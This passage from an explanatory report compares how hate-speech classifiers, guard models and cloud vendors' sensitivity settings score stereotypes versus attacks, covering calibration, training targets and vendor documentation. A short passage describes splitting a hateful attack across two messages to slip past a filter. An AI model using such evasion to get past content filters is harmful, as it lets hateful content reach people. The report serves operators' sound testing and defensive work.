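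Neither definition mentions stereotypes or quotations. Sentence 5 clearly belongs in the threatening category, but sentence 4 belongs there only if expulsion counts as serious harm. The definitions don't make clear whether sentence 2 expresses hate, so an operator would have to test how the classifier labels such sentences.

### Stance and context

A scale that gives each text one number can reflect the difference in stance between sentences 2 and 6 only by scoring sentence 6 lower. Microsoft does something similar when it ranks quoted slurs as low. In FlexGuard's formula for replies, each mitigating factor subtracts only 2 points, so a quoted generalisation starting at 50 would need six of them to fall below the threshold of 40. The formula for prompts has no deduction for mitigating factors, so sentence 6 gets a low score only if the language model chooses a low level from the start.

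Replies such as the earlier "Yes, all of them" pose a similar problem because their meaning depends on the question. FlexGuard's instructions first allow the user's question to be considered when judging whether the chatbot should have refused, then exclude it from "any risk calculation". A language model that followed the second rule literally would have to score the reply without using the question that shows whom it is about.

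*xList-Hate* (2026) replaces the single judgement with a checklist. One question asks whether the text targets people for a protected trait, and another asks whether it is hostile or derogatory, which includes negative generalisations. Other questions cover particular forms of attack. A checklist could include a separate question about stance, so that an operator could block generalisations the speaker asserts but allow those the speaker reports. A checklist doesn't determine how serious each form is. *xList-Hate* groups demeaning generalisations with portrayals of inferiority at the lower levels, while Microsoft ranks demeaning generalisations as low and portrayals of inferiority as medium.

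Context seemed to matter little to the public in an experiment reported in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025). The 2,622 German and American participants read invented social media posts and judged how hateful each was and what should happen to it. The content of the post strongly affected their answers, while the identities of the sender and the person addressed had almost no effect. But every sender was attacking someone, so the experiment has no bearing on sentence 6.

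### When people disagree about the order

Labellers often disagree about hate speech, especially near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that labellers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a widely used collection of labelled posts. They also disagreed on 950 test posts, and for 42.6% of these they differed only on whether the post was hateful or offensive. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), labellers sorted posts in eight languages into hateful, offensive and neutral. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

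Experts disagree too. In *BiaSWE* (2025), two to four experts judged each of 450 Swedish posts for hate speech and misogyny. At least one expert labelled 288 posts as hate speech, and the experts were unanimous on 172 of them. They seldom gave a post the same misogyny severity rating, though their ratings were usually close.

Some of this disagreement is only about strictness. Two people may both consider sentence 4 worse than sentence 2 but disagree on whether sentence 2 is bad enough to block. A threshold can accommodate this difference, and so can the model that Kennedy and colleagues used, where α raises or lowers all of a rater's answers by the same amount. UC Berkeley D-Lab, which publishes the ratings, calls α the rater's "survey interpretation bias". The model assumes that everyone ranks the comments in the same order, apart from chance variation.

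People's politics can change how they rank posts by severity. In the experiment by Munzert and colleagues, left-leaning respondents rated posts against women, Muslim immigrants and the political left as more hateful than right-leaning respondents did, but this was not true of posts against the political right, so they were not simply stricter overall. A left-leaning and a right-leaning person could therefore disagree about which of two posts is worse, and no threshold would satisfy both.

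Calls for exclusion also ranked lower with the respondents than they do on the written scales. The researchers classed "Muslims should be banned from coming into our country" as moderate discrimination and "Muslims should be deported" as extreme discrimination. Respondents chose no sanction for most posts in either class, but they sanctioned 84% of the posts with extreme violence in the United States and 90% in Germany. If FlexGuard treats a call for deportation like "Drive all XX people out", it would block the deportation post even at its loose threshold. The comparison is rough because the wording of the discriminatory posts varied with the target group, and some were much milder than a call for deportation.

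Views of severity also differ between countries. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021). Participants stated how much they would fine the person who posted each type and how much Facebook should spend on removing it. Calls for exclusion ranked as more severe in Brazil and the United States than elsewhere, while dehumanisation, such as calling people from a certain country insects, ranked as more severe in Vietnam and Indonesia. These comparisons are between countries, so they don't prove whether any one country ranks exclusion above or below dehumanisation. Across all 66 types, the countries agreed most about the mildest and the most severe content and least about the middle.

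The same survey suggests that a scale like FlexGuard's may not be evenly spaced. In American participants' free answers, the most severe type was almost 15 times as bad as the mildest, but on a five-point scale it was less than twice as bad. Uneven spacing doesn't affect blocking, which depends only on whether a score reaches the threshold. It could mislead an operator who averages the scores in a log, since one call for violence at 100 would count the same as two generalisations at 50.

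Even with detailed instructions, people and language models often choose different labels. Ding and colleagues had people label 1,000 texts covering all kinds of harm, and the best of three language models matched their labels on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies before any correction. Agreement was closer on how the texts ranked by severity. The correlation between the model's scores and the human severity levels was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for replies, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. But the people and the model worked from the same kind of rubric, so this agreement doesn't show that users would rank the texts the same way. If a scale ranks "drive them out" above "people from X are insects" but an operator's users consider the insect comparison worse, no threshold on that scale will block the comparison and allow the call for expulsion.

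## How does a classifier turn a sentence into a score?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so a written severity scale affects its scores only through the labels. Some filters are small models that output a score directly. Others are guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", models that learn from graded labels, or models that read the operator's policy along with each message. For all but the last type, the score for "people from X are unreliable" depends mostly on how people labelled similar sentences.

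### Small classifiers

IBM's filter for hate, abuse and profanity is an encoder, a language model that reads text but doesn't write any. Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity*, describe how IBM built it. The smallest English version works like this:

1. The filter splits the text into sentences and each sentence into tokens, then adds a special marker at the start.
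2. It turns each token into a vector, here a list of 576 numbers.
3. Four layers adjust every vector in light of the others, so "bad" has a different vector in "not bad" than in "very bad". The marker's vector comes to represent the whole sentence.
4. A last layer turns the marker's vector into two numbers, one for "harmful" and one for "acceptable", and converts them into a score between 0 and 1.

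IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* defines the score as the likelihood that a sentence contains inappropriate content, so it measures confidence. Tillmann and colleagues give the scores for four versions of the sentence "Those people are ... indeed":

| Words in the gap | Score |
|---|---|
| "very nice" | 0.0003 |
| "very bad" | 0.3588 |
| "shamelessly bad" | 0.6120 |
| a swear word followed by "bad" | 0.9836 |

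The last three sentences make nearly the same claim about the same people, but a threshold of 0.5 blocks only two of them. In the third, the fragment "shame" influenced the verdict most. The researchers chose the sentences by hand, so they illustrate the method but don't prove how it behaves in general. Still, "people from X are unreliable" contains no swear word or strong insult and could easily score below 0.5. Because one score covers hate, abuse and profanity, a message swearing about a late parcel may score higher than one politely condemning a whole nationality.

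The training labels can make this worse. English has many datasets labelled for hate speech, but other languages have fewer. For some of those languages, IBM created extra examples from lists of toxic words, labelling a sentence harmful if it contained a listed word and acceptable if it didn't. Under this rule, "people from X are unreliable" and "drive them all out" are acceptable, while a sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it is harmful. IBM then ran a classifier trained partly on these labels over web text, and people removed the false blocks from a sample of what it flagged with high confidence. Because they checked only flagged text, they couldn't recover generalisations that the classifier had already learned to pass.

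Scoring each sentence separately can also hide the speaker's stance. If a user writes "My manager sent me this. People from X are unreliable.", the second sentence on its own looks like the user's opinion.

Because the model is so small, each check takes about 4 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip and about 9 on four ordinary processor cores. An operator can therefore check every message and answer without a noticeable delay.

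### Guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe"

A guard model writes its verdict as a word. The filter puts the message into a set of instructions that lists the kinds of forbidden content and asks for a verdict. Before the model writes the first word, it assigns a number called a logit to every possible next token. The filter takes the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", written z below, ignores all the others, and converts the two into a probability:

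p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

If the logit is 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or about 0.69. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 5.2 and 4.4 would also give 0.69. IBM's small classifier uses the same formula for its last two numbers.

This probability measures the classifier's confidence that the text is unsafe under the policy used to label its training data. If that policy bans stereotypes, "people from X are unreliable" and a call to attack people from X are both labelled "unsafe", and training pushes both probabilities towards 1. If the policy allows stereotypes, training pushes the probability for the generalisation towards 0. A probability of 0.69 may mean that similar training examples had conflicting labels, or that few examples resembled the text. It doesn't mean the text is moderately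 harmful.

### Calibration

A guard model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the texts it gives a 0.69 probability of being unsafe, 69% should be labelled "unsafe" in the test data. A model calibrated under one policy can be badly calibrated for an operator with a different policy.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted texts into bands according to the model's confidence in its verdict, whichever verdict it gave, and compared confidence with accuracy in each band:

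error = Σ (texts in the band / all texts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model judges 100 texts. For 80 of them, its average confidence is 95%, but it judges only 68 correctly, or 85%. For the other 20, its confidence is 65% and it judges 13 correctly, which is also 65%. The calibration error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0%, or 8%.

All nine guard models in the study were poorly calibrated on average. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. A model can classify well and still be badly calibrated. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into ignoring their training, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had a calibration error of 34.9%.

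Most of the errors came from overconfidence. Several models gave most of their verdicts with a confidence of 90% or more, so p(unsafe) was below 0.1 or above 0.9 for most texts. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 on such a model will change few verdicts. The study covered all kinds of harm and models from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may not apply to current filters.

One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by the same constant before the conversion. Dividing 1.2 and 0.4 by 2 lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues found that this helped most with replies. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the texts, so a generalisation that scored above a call for violence before the correction still does afterwards. Even a perfectly calibrated score measures the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the text.

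### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba that labels content "safe", "unsafe" or, if its harmfulness depends on context or on the policy, "controversial". Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

The training data contained few examples with this label, so the Qwen Team created more:

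1. The researchers split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, they trained one strict model and one lenient model by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Both models labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the text became "controversial".
4. The researchers then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Finally, they used a larger model to correct labelling errors.

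The report contradicts itself about the second step. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, but then says that the strict model received extra safe examples and the lenient model extra unsafe ones, which should have had the opposite effect. The second passage probably swaps the two models. This doesn't affect the "controversial" label, which depends only on the two models disagreeing.

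The method labels texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, whether they are mildly hateful or just unclear. "People from X are unreliable" could plausibly get the label because a small change in the training data could change its classification. "Drive them all out" might get it too if the models can't identify whom "them" refers to. In strict mode, an operator would block both the mildly hateful and the unclear texts.

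Qwen3Guard also outputs a category of harm, but the category doesn't separate generalisations from attacks, because stereotypes, hate speech, insults and harassment all fall under "unethical acts". An operator who blocks that category to stop hate speech also blocks stereotypes, unless the two receive different verdicts.

The Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model wouldn't learn to flag the word "make". This would also be useful for hateful generalisations, with pairs such as "people from X are unreliable" and "trains from X are unreliable". Without them, a model might learn to flag any complaint that mentions X.

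The standard classifier scores a whole prompt or answer. Another kind checks each token as the chatbot writes it, so the filter can stop an answer partway through. The sentence "people from X are unreliable" becomes a discriminatory generalisation only at its last word, so the filter has nothing to stop before then.

### FlexGuard's graded scores

Ding and colleagues wanted FlexGuard to output a severity score from 0 to 100, but their training texts were labelled only "safe" or "unsafe", so they had a language model score each text according to their rubric. The paper repeats the figures mentioned earlier for agreement with human labels, 69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on replies, when it describes the labelling of its separate test set, so one pair may be a copying error.

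Some of the rubric scores conflicted with the original labels. The researchers corrected this by rescaling:

target = a + (rubric score / 100) × (b − a)

For a text originally labelled "safe", a is 0 and b is 40, and for one labelled "unsafe", a is 40 and b is 100. Agreement with the human labels then rose slightly, to 72.1% on prompts and 65.1% on replies.

Rescaling has a large effect on generalisations. "People from XX place are unreliable" scores 45 to 50 on the rubric. A rubric score of 48 becomes 0.48 × 40 = 19.2 if the original label was "safe", and 40 + 0.48 × 60 = 68.8 if it was "unsafe". The first target is just below FlexGuard's strict threshold of 20, and the second is above its loose threshold of 60. A filter that reproduced these targets exactly would therefore pass the sentence at all three settings if an older collection had labelled it "safe", and block it at all three if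 the label was "unsafe". Under the rubric as written, the moderate setting should block the sentence and the loose setting should allow it.

If the researchers applied the formula to every text, as they describe, the band from 40 to 60 also lost its original purpose of marking stereotypes. A target falls in that band only if the text was labelled "unsafe" in the older collection and the language model gave it a rubric score below about 33. Most texts in the band would therefore be ones that the model rated fairly harmless despite their "unsafe" label.

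The formula preserves the order of texts within each label. "Drive all XX people out", with a rubric score of 77 and the label "unsafe", gets a target of 86.2, well above 68.8. An operator who wants to block calls for expulsion but allow generalisations could try a threshold of about 75, if tests on real messages confirm the gap.

Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard on these targets in two stages. It first learned to imitate worked examples that explain the reasoning and then state a category and a score. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers for each text, and the training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. The main part of the reward depends on the score:

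score reward = 2 − 4 × |prediction − target| / E

E is the largest possible error for that target, which is the larger of the target and 100 minus the target. If the target is 48 and the model predicts 70, the error is 22 and E is 52, so the reward is 2 − 4 × 22/52, or about 0.31. The reward ranges from −2 for the worst possible prediction to 2 for a perfect one. The model also gains 1 point for the right category of harm and loses 1 for a wrong one.

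The older label affects this stage too. For "People from XX place are unreliable", a prediction of 70 receives a nearly perfect score reward of about 1.93 if the target is 68.8, but a negative reward of about −0.51 if the target is 19.2.

Graded labels seem to carry information that yes-or-no labels lack. Ding and colleagues trained one model on yes-or-no labels and another on random scores, low for safe texts and high for unsafe ones. The model trained on random scores did worse on replies, with an average F1 of 58.5% against 64.6%. With scores from the rubric, the average rose to 75.3%. A scale from 0 to 100 therefore doesn't help a filter unless its training included some judgement of severity.

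### Models that read the operator's policy

The classifiers described so far learn a policy from examples or training targets, so changing the policy usually means relabelling the examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that takes a written policy and the text to judge as inputs. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict.

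An operator could write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that treats generalisations differently depending on who makes them. The policy could block a chatbot's answer that attributes a bad trait to a whole group, allow the same sentence in a user's message, and always allow users to report or criticise it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens that define the key terms and include examples from both sides of the boundary. It also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which is good advice here because a policy against "generally negative claims about groups" would leave the model to determine which claims count.

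Small differences in a policy's wording can greatly change what a filter removes. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two hate policies for language models acting as moderators. The permissive one removes content only if it explicitly dehumanises people because of a protected trait. It would allow "people from X are unreliable", but also "drive them all out", which demands expulsion without comparing anyone to animals or vermin. The restrictive one removes anything derogatory or disrespectful, whatever the intent, as well as doubtful cases. It would block the generalisation and probably also an employee's message, "My manager said people from X are unreliable. How do I complain?" To allow generalisations and block attacks, a policy has to mention exclusion and violence as well as dehumanisation, and make an exception for quotation.

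Even a well-written policy helps only if the model applies it correctly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy it was given, and the smaller one 43.6%. The test is harsh because one mistake under any policy makes the whole answer wrong. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy alone.

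More recent tests are no more encouraging about definitions. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested models, including the commercial model Jev, that accept a written definition but choose from fixed answers without writing out their reasoning. They gave each model the definition of hate speech used to label a collection of texts, then checked whether its verdicts matched the labels better than without the definition. The definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the verdicts. The 28 comparisons also included CoPE, a model trained to follow written policies. Agreement with the labels clearly improved in eight comparisons, clearly worsened in eight, and showed no clear change in twelve.

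These results don't prove that the models ignored the definitions, because a model may correctly apply a definition to a text that the original labellers judged carelessly. Either way, adding a sentence about stereotypes to the policy may change many verdicts, and an operator can only find out whether the new verdicts are right by testing the model on labelled messages.

Past decisions may help a classifier more than definitions do. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, had Jev apply 41 rules from Facebook's hate-speech policy. Jev had to pick the rule each sentence broke, or none. With the written rules alone, it was right 29.4% of the time. Adding the five most similar sentences from earlier decisions raised this to 51.6%. Laya, an openly available model, improved only from 6.2% to 15.5%. An operator who wants consistent treatment of generalisations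 could therefore store decisions about real messages and supply the closest ones with each check, but past mistakes would then influence new verdicts.

Jev's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether it is right. In a version of the Facebook test that supplied past decisions without the written rules, Jev was right in 75.8% of the cases where its confidence was at least 0.8, compared with 51.0% overall. That is still too low for an operator to treat its high-confidence verdicts as certain.

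Policy-reading models can also be inconsistent in ways that a fixed classifier can't. *LPG* (2026) measures how often a model gives the same verdict when the policies are reordered, which shouldn't change the verdict. According to OpenAI's user guide, adding policies to the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy. An operator who adds a rule about spam should therefore check whether the verdicts on hate have changed.

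Writing out reasoning takes time. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model that writes out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds per check, while another of the same size that reasons in internal vectors took 57 and was slightly more accurate on prompts. Paschalides and colleagues timed Jev at 336 milliseconds and GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, at 1,426. For 1,000 texts, Jev cost about 3 cents and GPT-6 Sol about $1.18. Checking both the user's message and the chatbot's answer doubles the time and cost.

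At OpenAI, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing power in some product launches. To reduce this, the company first runs small, fast classifiers in some areas and sends only the relevant content to the slower model. If an operator does the same for hate, the first classifier has to be sensitive to generalisations. One that learned from lists of toxic words would probably give "people from X are unreliable" a low score, so the slower model, which has the operator's policy, would never receive the sentence.

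## What does changing the sensitivity setting do in current products?

Changing the sensitivity setting moves the threshold but doesn't change the classifier's scores. Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for running AI models, applies the threshold to the severity of the content, while Amazon Bedrock applies it to the classifier's confidence that the content is hateful. If a shop picks the middle level, Microsoft's filter should therefore pass "people from X are unreliable" because the remark is mild, while Amazon's should block it if the classifier's confidence is fairly high.

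### Levels and defaults

The table below covers eight products as their makers described them in 2026. It includes three suppliers not yet mentioned. ServiceNow's *Activate offensiveness protection for generative AI* describes a filter in office workflow software, and Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes one for the French company's language models. Miro, an online whiteboard, filters the prompts that a company's staff write to the whiteboard's AI features.

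| Product | What the threshold measures | What each level blocks | Default for hate | Separate levels for input and output? | Stricter direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | severity | Low: low and above; Medium: medium and above; High: high only | Medium | yes | towards Low |
| Amazon Bedrock | confidence | High: low and above; Medium: medium and above; Low: high only | Medium in the web console; the API has none | yes | towards High |
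| Gemini developer API | confidence | Block most: low and above; Block some: medium and above; Block few: high only | Off | no, one level covers both | towards Block most |
| Google's enterprise platform | confidence or severity; in the web console, confidence only | same three levels | Off | filters output only | towards Block most |
| IBM | confidence | scores at or above a number from 0 to 1; 1 turns the filter off | on, value not stated | yes | towards 0 |
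| ServiceNow | "severity" | Low: slightest hints; Medium: clear or moderate; High: highly offensive only | inactive | no, one level per workflow | towards Low |
| Mistral AI | not stated | scores above a number from 0 to 1; 1 turns the category off | value not stated | built-in filter checks input only | towards 0 |
| Miro | severity, partly mixed with subtlety | Strict: subtle or coded hate too; Default: explicit hate; Minimal: severe only | Default | filters input only | towards Strict |

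Bedrock's default sensitivity depends on how the operator sets up the filter. *Policy*, from Turbot, which sells cloud management tools, lists medium as the web console's default for both input and output. Programmers who use the API, the interface through which one program calls another, must choose both levels themselves, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*.

With these defaults, the customer who wrote "people from X are unreliable" would probably get an answer from a shop whose chatbot runs on Foundry and a fixed reply from one on Bedrock. On Gemini, the response would depend on the model alone. Operators who never change the setting therefore still have a policy on generalisations, which depends on their supplier.

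Google's enterprise documentation is also inconsistent about the default level. It lists the default as "off" for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but the instructions for one way of calling the service still list it as "medium and above". Operators can avoid the problem by always setting the level themselves.

### What each product counts as hate

A stricter level catches generalisations only if the classifier treats them as hate, and the products define hate differently. AWS's definition includes language that "criticizes" a group because of its identity, and Mistral AI's includes content that expresses prejudice. Both definitions cover "people from X are unreliable".

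Google defines hate speech differently in two of its services. On the enterprise platform, it means negative or harmful comments about identity, which includes the remark "People from X are unreliable." For the developer API, it means content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes, and the remark does not clearly do either. A developer who moves a chatbot from one service to the other may therefore be changing the policy as well as the threshold, although the level names are the same.

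IBM defines hate speech as content intended to hurt, humiliate or insult a group's members or to promote violence, so a customer complaining about a parcel may not count. IBM offers a second filter, based on its guard model Granite Guardian, whose "social bias" category covers prejudiced statements about identity. That category is close to a setting for discriminatory generalisations, but the filter is off by default and checks only users' messages.

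A classifier may not follow its vendor's written definition exactly, but the definition shows an operator which sentences to test first.

### Which way is stricter?

"High" is the strictest level on Bedrock but the most lenient severity threshold on Foundry. On Bedrock the word describes the strength of the filter, while on Foundry it describes the mildest content that the filter blocks.

Microsoft mixes up the strictest and least strict settings in its own documentation. In the table of thresholds, Microsoft correctly explains that Low flags content of low severity and higher, but calls it the "least restrictive setting". It calls High, which flags only the most severe content, the "most restrictive". The error was still there in June 2026, and Microsoft repeats it in the overview of Foundry's filters. In an older manual, Microsoft correctly described filtering low, medium and high content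 as the strictest configuration.

The mistake probably comes from Foundry's web portal, where operators choose how much to block instead of a severity level. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, an independent guide, says the portal's "High blocking" option stops low, medium and high severity content, while "Lowest blocking" stops only high severity content. Someone may have copied the portal's descriptions into a table of severity thresholds, where they have the opposite meaning.

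The confusion has already wasted at least one customer's time. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, reported spending four hours with Microsoft's support staff because the filter was blocking content for no apparent reason. The staff recommended "high", believing that it would allow more severe content, but the filter then blocked more. Switching to "low" fixed the problem. This is one customer's account, but it is consistent with the portal's labels.

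Microsoft's advice to new operators is also risky if taken literally. Microsoft recommends starting restrictive, with "higher severity thresholds", and adjusting downward later. But an operator who sets the threshold to high starts with the most lenient level that still blocks anything.

The setting's labels have different meanings in other Microsoft products. For AI features that run on Windows, developers set the highest severity of content that may pass, so "low" is stricter than the default, "medium". Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, has a five-step strictness slider from "lowest" to "highest", with "high" as the default, according to *Control 1.27*, an independent compliance guide. A company that uses both could have a strict filter set to "low" on Windows and "high" in Copilot Studio.

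Names such as Miro's "Strict" and "Minimal" avoid this confusion. In products without such clear names, an operator can find out which end of the scale is stricter by sending a few mild stereotypes through a test chatbot at both ends. The stricter end should block more of them. A call for violence is a poor test because both ends may block it.

Microsoft is also testing a questionnaire that recommends filters based on a description of the chatbot. It recommends stricter filtering if the public will use the chatbot and lighter controls if only staff will. The operator can review and change these settings before saving them, but would still need to know whether a higher level means stricter or lighter filtering.

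### Two sentences through both kinds of filter

Two of the earlier test sentences, the plain generalisation and the ambiguous call for expulsion, show how much the scale matters. Suppose a classifier gives them these scores, which are invented:

| Sentence | Confidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| "People from X are unreliable." | high | low |
| "Drive them all out." | low | high |

The two kinds of threshold then give the following results:

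| Level | Severity: "unreliable" | Severity: "drive them all out" | Confidence: "unreliable" | Confidence: "drive them all out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (low and above) | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Middle (medium and above) | passes | blocks | blocks | passes |
| Lenient (high only) | passes | blocks | blocks | passes |

The two filters already differ at the middle level, in the same way as they did on the earlier remark about Belgians and the call to get rid of "them".

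A more lenient confidence filter lets through texts that the classifier is less sure are hateful, which may include quotations, sarcasm and coded attacks. If an operator on Bedrock lowers the filter strength to allow stereotypes, the filter may still block the most obvious ones while letting through some veiled attacks. But lowering it could also stop the filter from wrongly blocking "My manager said people from X are unreliable. How do I complain?" if the quotation makes the classifier less sure.

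Google gives a similar warning about its developer API, which blocks text based only on its probability of being unsafe. "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the slashing more severe. A threshold between their probabilities would block the first sentence and allow the second.

The enterprise platform's default method blocks a text if either its confidence score or its severity score reaches the threshold. With the invented scores, it would block both sentences at every level except "off", the generalisation because of its high confidence and "drive them all out" because of its high severity. This suits an operator who wants to stop both, but no level of this method lets an operator allow plain generalisations and still block attacks.

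The combined rule can also block a text that is probably harmless. In a sample result published by Google, a text has a hate probability of 0.11 (negligible) and a severity of 0.28 (low). At the strictest level, the combined rule would block that text because its severity reaches "low". The same level in Google's web console would pass it, because the console uses only the probability. Two employees who choose "block most", one in the console and one in code, could therefore be running different filters.

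### When the scale is unclear

A severity filter may do worse on "drive them all out" than the invented scores suggest. Microsoft's filter returns a severity level for hate but no separate confidence score. If the classifier can't determine whether "them" means refugees or broken chairs, it may rate the sentence as safe, and then no sensitivity setting would block it.

Splitting an attack over two messages could make this more likely. For example, someone could name the group in one message and write "Drive them all out" in the next. In Microsoft's instructions for developers, the hate check applies to the user's latest message, and it's unclear whether the classifier uses earlier messages to interpret it. Operators should therefore test such pairs.

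Some vendors treat subtle hate speech as if it were mild. Miro's default level blocks explicit hate, and only the strict level adds "subtle or coded hate speech", which Miro groups with content of low to moderate risk. A coded call for violence is subtle but severe, and Miro's description doesn't make clear which level blocks it. ServiceNow calls its levels "severity", yet its lowest level flags "even the slightest hints of offensive content". A hint could be a mild insult or a serious one in veiled language. The setting also covers offensive language in general, so a company that chooses "low" to catch stereotypes may end up flagging a lot of ordinary rudeness.

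AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduces a service, launched in June 2026, that returns a number for hate instead of applying a named level. The number's name, "severityScore", makes AWS's terminology less clear, because *Example configurations, results, and scores* explains that a higher score means a stronger match to the category, which sounds more like confidence. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the service only reports what it detects, so the operator has to program the blocking as well as choose the threshold, where lower values are stricter.

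An operator could test whether the score reflects confidence or severity by comparing two unambiguous sentences, "people from X are unreliable" and a direct call to attack people from X. If both score close to 1, the score behaves like confidence. If the call for violence scores far higher, the score behaves more like severity, although a classifier trained to ignore stereotypes would give the same result. Testing a larger set of mild and severe sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

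### Different levels for messages and answers

An operator may want to allow generalisations in customers' messages, which usually reach nobody else, but block them in the chatbot's answers. On Foundry, the operator could set the severity threshold to medium for messages and low for answers. By Microsoft's definitions, the filter would then allow the customer's remark about people from X, block an answer making the same claim, and still block most attacks in both messages and answers.

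Bedrock also has separate levels, but they don't help as much here. Even the lowest strength blocks text that the classifier confidently labels as hate, so it could still block a plain generalisation from a customer. The operator could set the input filter to record hits without blocking them, while the output filter keeps blocking the answers it flags. But attacks in customers' messages would then also reach the model, and the operator would have to rely on the model's training and the output filter to handle them.

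Google's enterprise platform comes closest to this arrangement because its adjustable filter applies only to answers. Google's developer API applies one hate-speech level to both user messages and answers. Mistral AI's built-in filter checks only user messages, which is the reverse of what such an operator needs. To check answers, the operator has to send them to Mistral AI's separate moderation service and write the rule for blocking them.

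Operators can sometimes also vary the level by task. Foundry lets a program specify a different filter configuration for a single request, so a shop could use a more lenient one for a form where employees report discrimination. ServiceNow sets the level separately for each workflow.

### When changing the level has no effect

In some products, the chosen level doesn't always apply. On Foundry, an agent (a chatbot that can also use tools) can have its own filter configuration, which completely replaces the underlying model's. If the model's hate threshold is low and the agent's is high, the agent uses the high threshold, which is more lenient. Miro's moderation level has no effect if a company connects its own language model provider.

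The sensitivity level also has no effect if the filter fails. When Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in the technical result. Mistral AI lets operators choose to block messages instead. A shop would rarely want every customer to get an error during a short outage, but an operator with little tolerance for hateful content might accept that.

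Mistral AI's sample code sets thresholds for sexual content and self-harm but none for hate. A sample response for a blocked message shows a hate threshold of 1, the value that disables a category. The two samples may not belong together, but setting the hate threshold explicitly would be safer than assuming that a default applies.

The same level can also produce different results after an upgrade. Google doesn't change the adjustable filter for a model it has released, but may change it for the next model. Mistral AI warns that when it improves its classifier, operators may need to recalibrate their own thresholds. AWS leaves existing filters on its older "Classic" version unless the operator switches to "Standard". An operator who has tested which generalisations a level blocks should repeat the test before upgrading.

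### What vendors don't publish

As of late 2026, none of these vendors appears to have published error rates for each level. Miro warns that its strict level causes more false blocks, and IBM warns that a low threshold may flag safe content, but neither gives a number. An operator can't learn from the documentation how many acceptable messages "medium" blocks on Bedrock, or how many more "high" would block.

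The closest thing to such a figure comes from AWS. *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports that the Standard version improved recall, the share of harmful content the filter catches, by more than 15% over Classic. This compares the two versions across all harmful content, so it doesn't show how either one handles hate at a particular strength or how often it blocks a generalisation.

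Vendors also usually don't explain where one level ends and the next begins. AWS doesn't give the probability at which "medium" confidence becomes "high". In Google's sample results for its enterprise platform, a severity score of 0.28 counts as low and 0.31 as medium, while a probability score of 0.72 counts as medium. If Google uses the same boundaries for every category and model, medium severity starts at about 0.3, but medium probability extends to at least 0.72. Medium severity and medium probability therefore can't be treated as equivalent.

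Mistral AI chose the default thresholds that performed best on an internal test set, but did not say what counted as best. If the test set contained few discriminatory generalisations, or labelled them as acceptable, the defaults could be a poor choice for an operator who wants to block them.

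## How well do filters tell the two apart, and which groups bear the errors?

Most of the evidence on filters' errors comes from outside researchers. The studies below show that filters catch open hate much more often than stereotypes or veiled hate. They also show that filters wrongly block harmless texts about some groups, such as gay, Jewish and Muslim people, more often than harmless texts about others. None of the studies tested a filter on matched pairs such as "people from X are unreliable" and "drive people from X out".

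### Stereotypes and open hate

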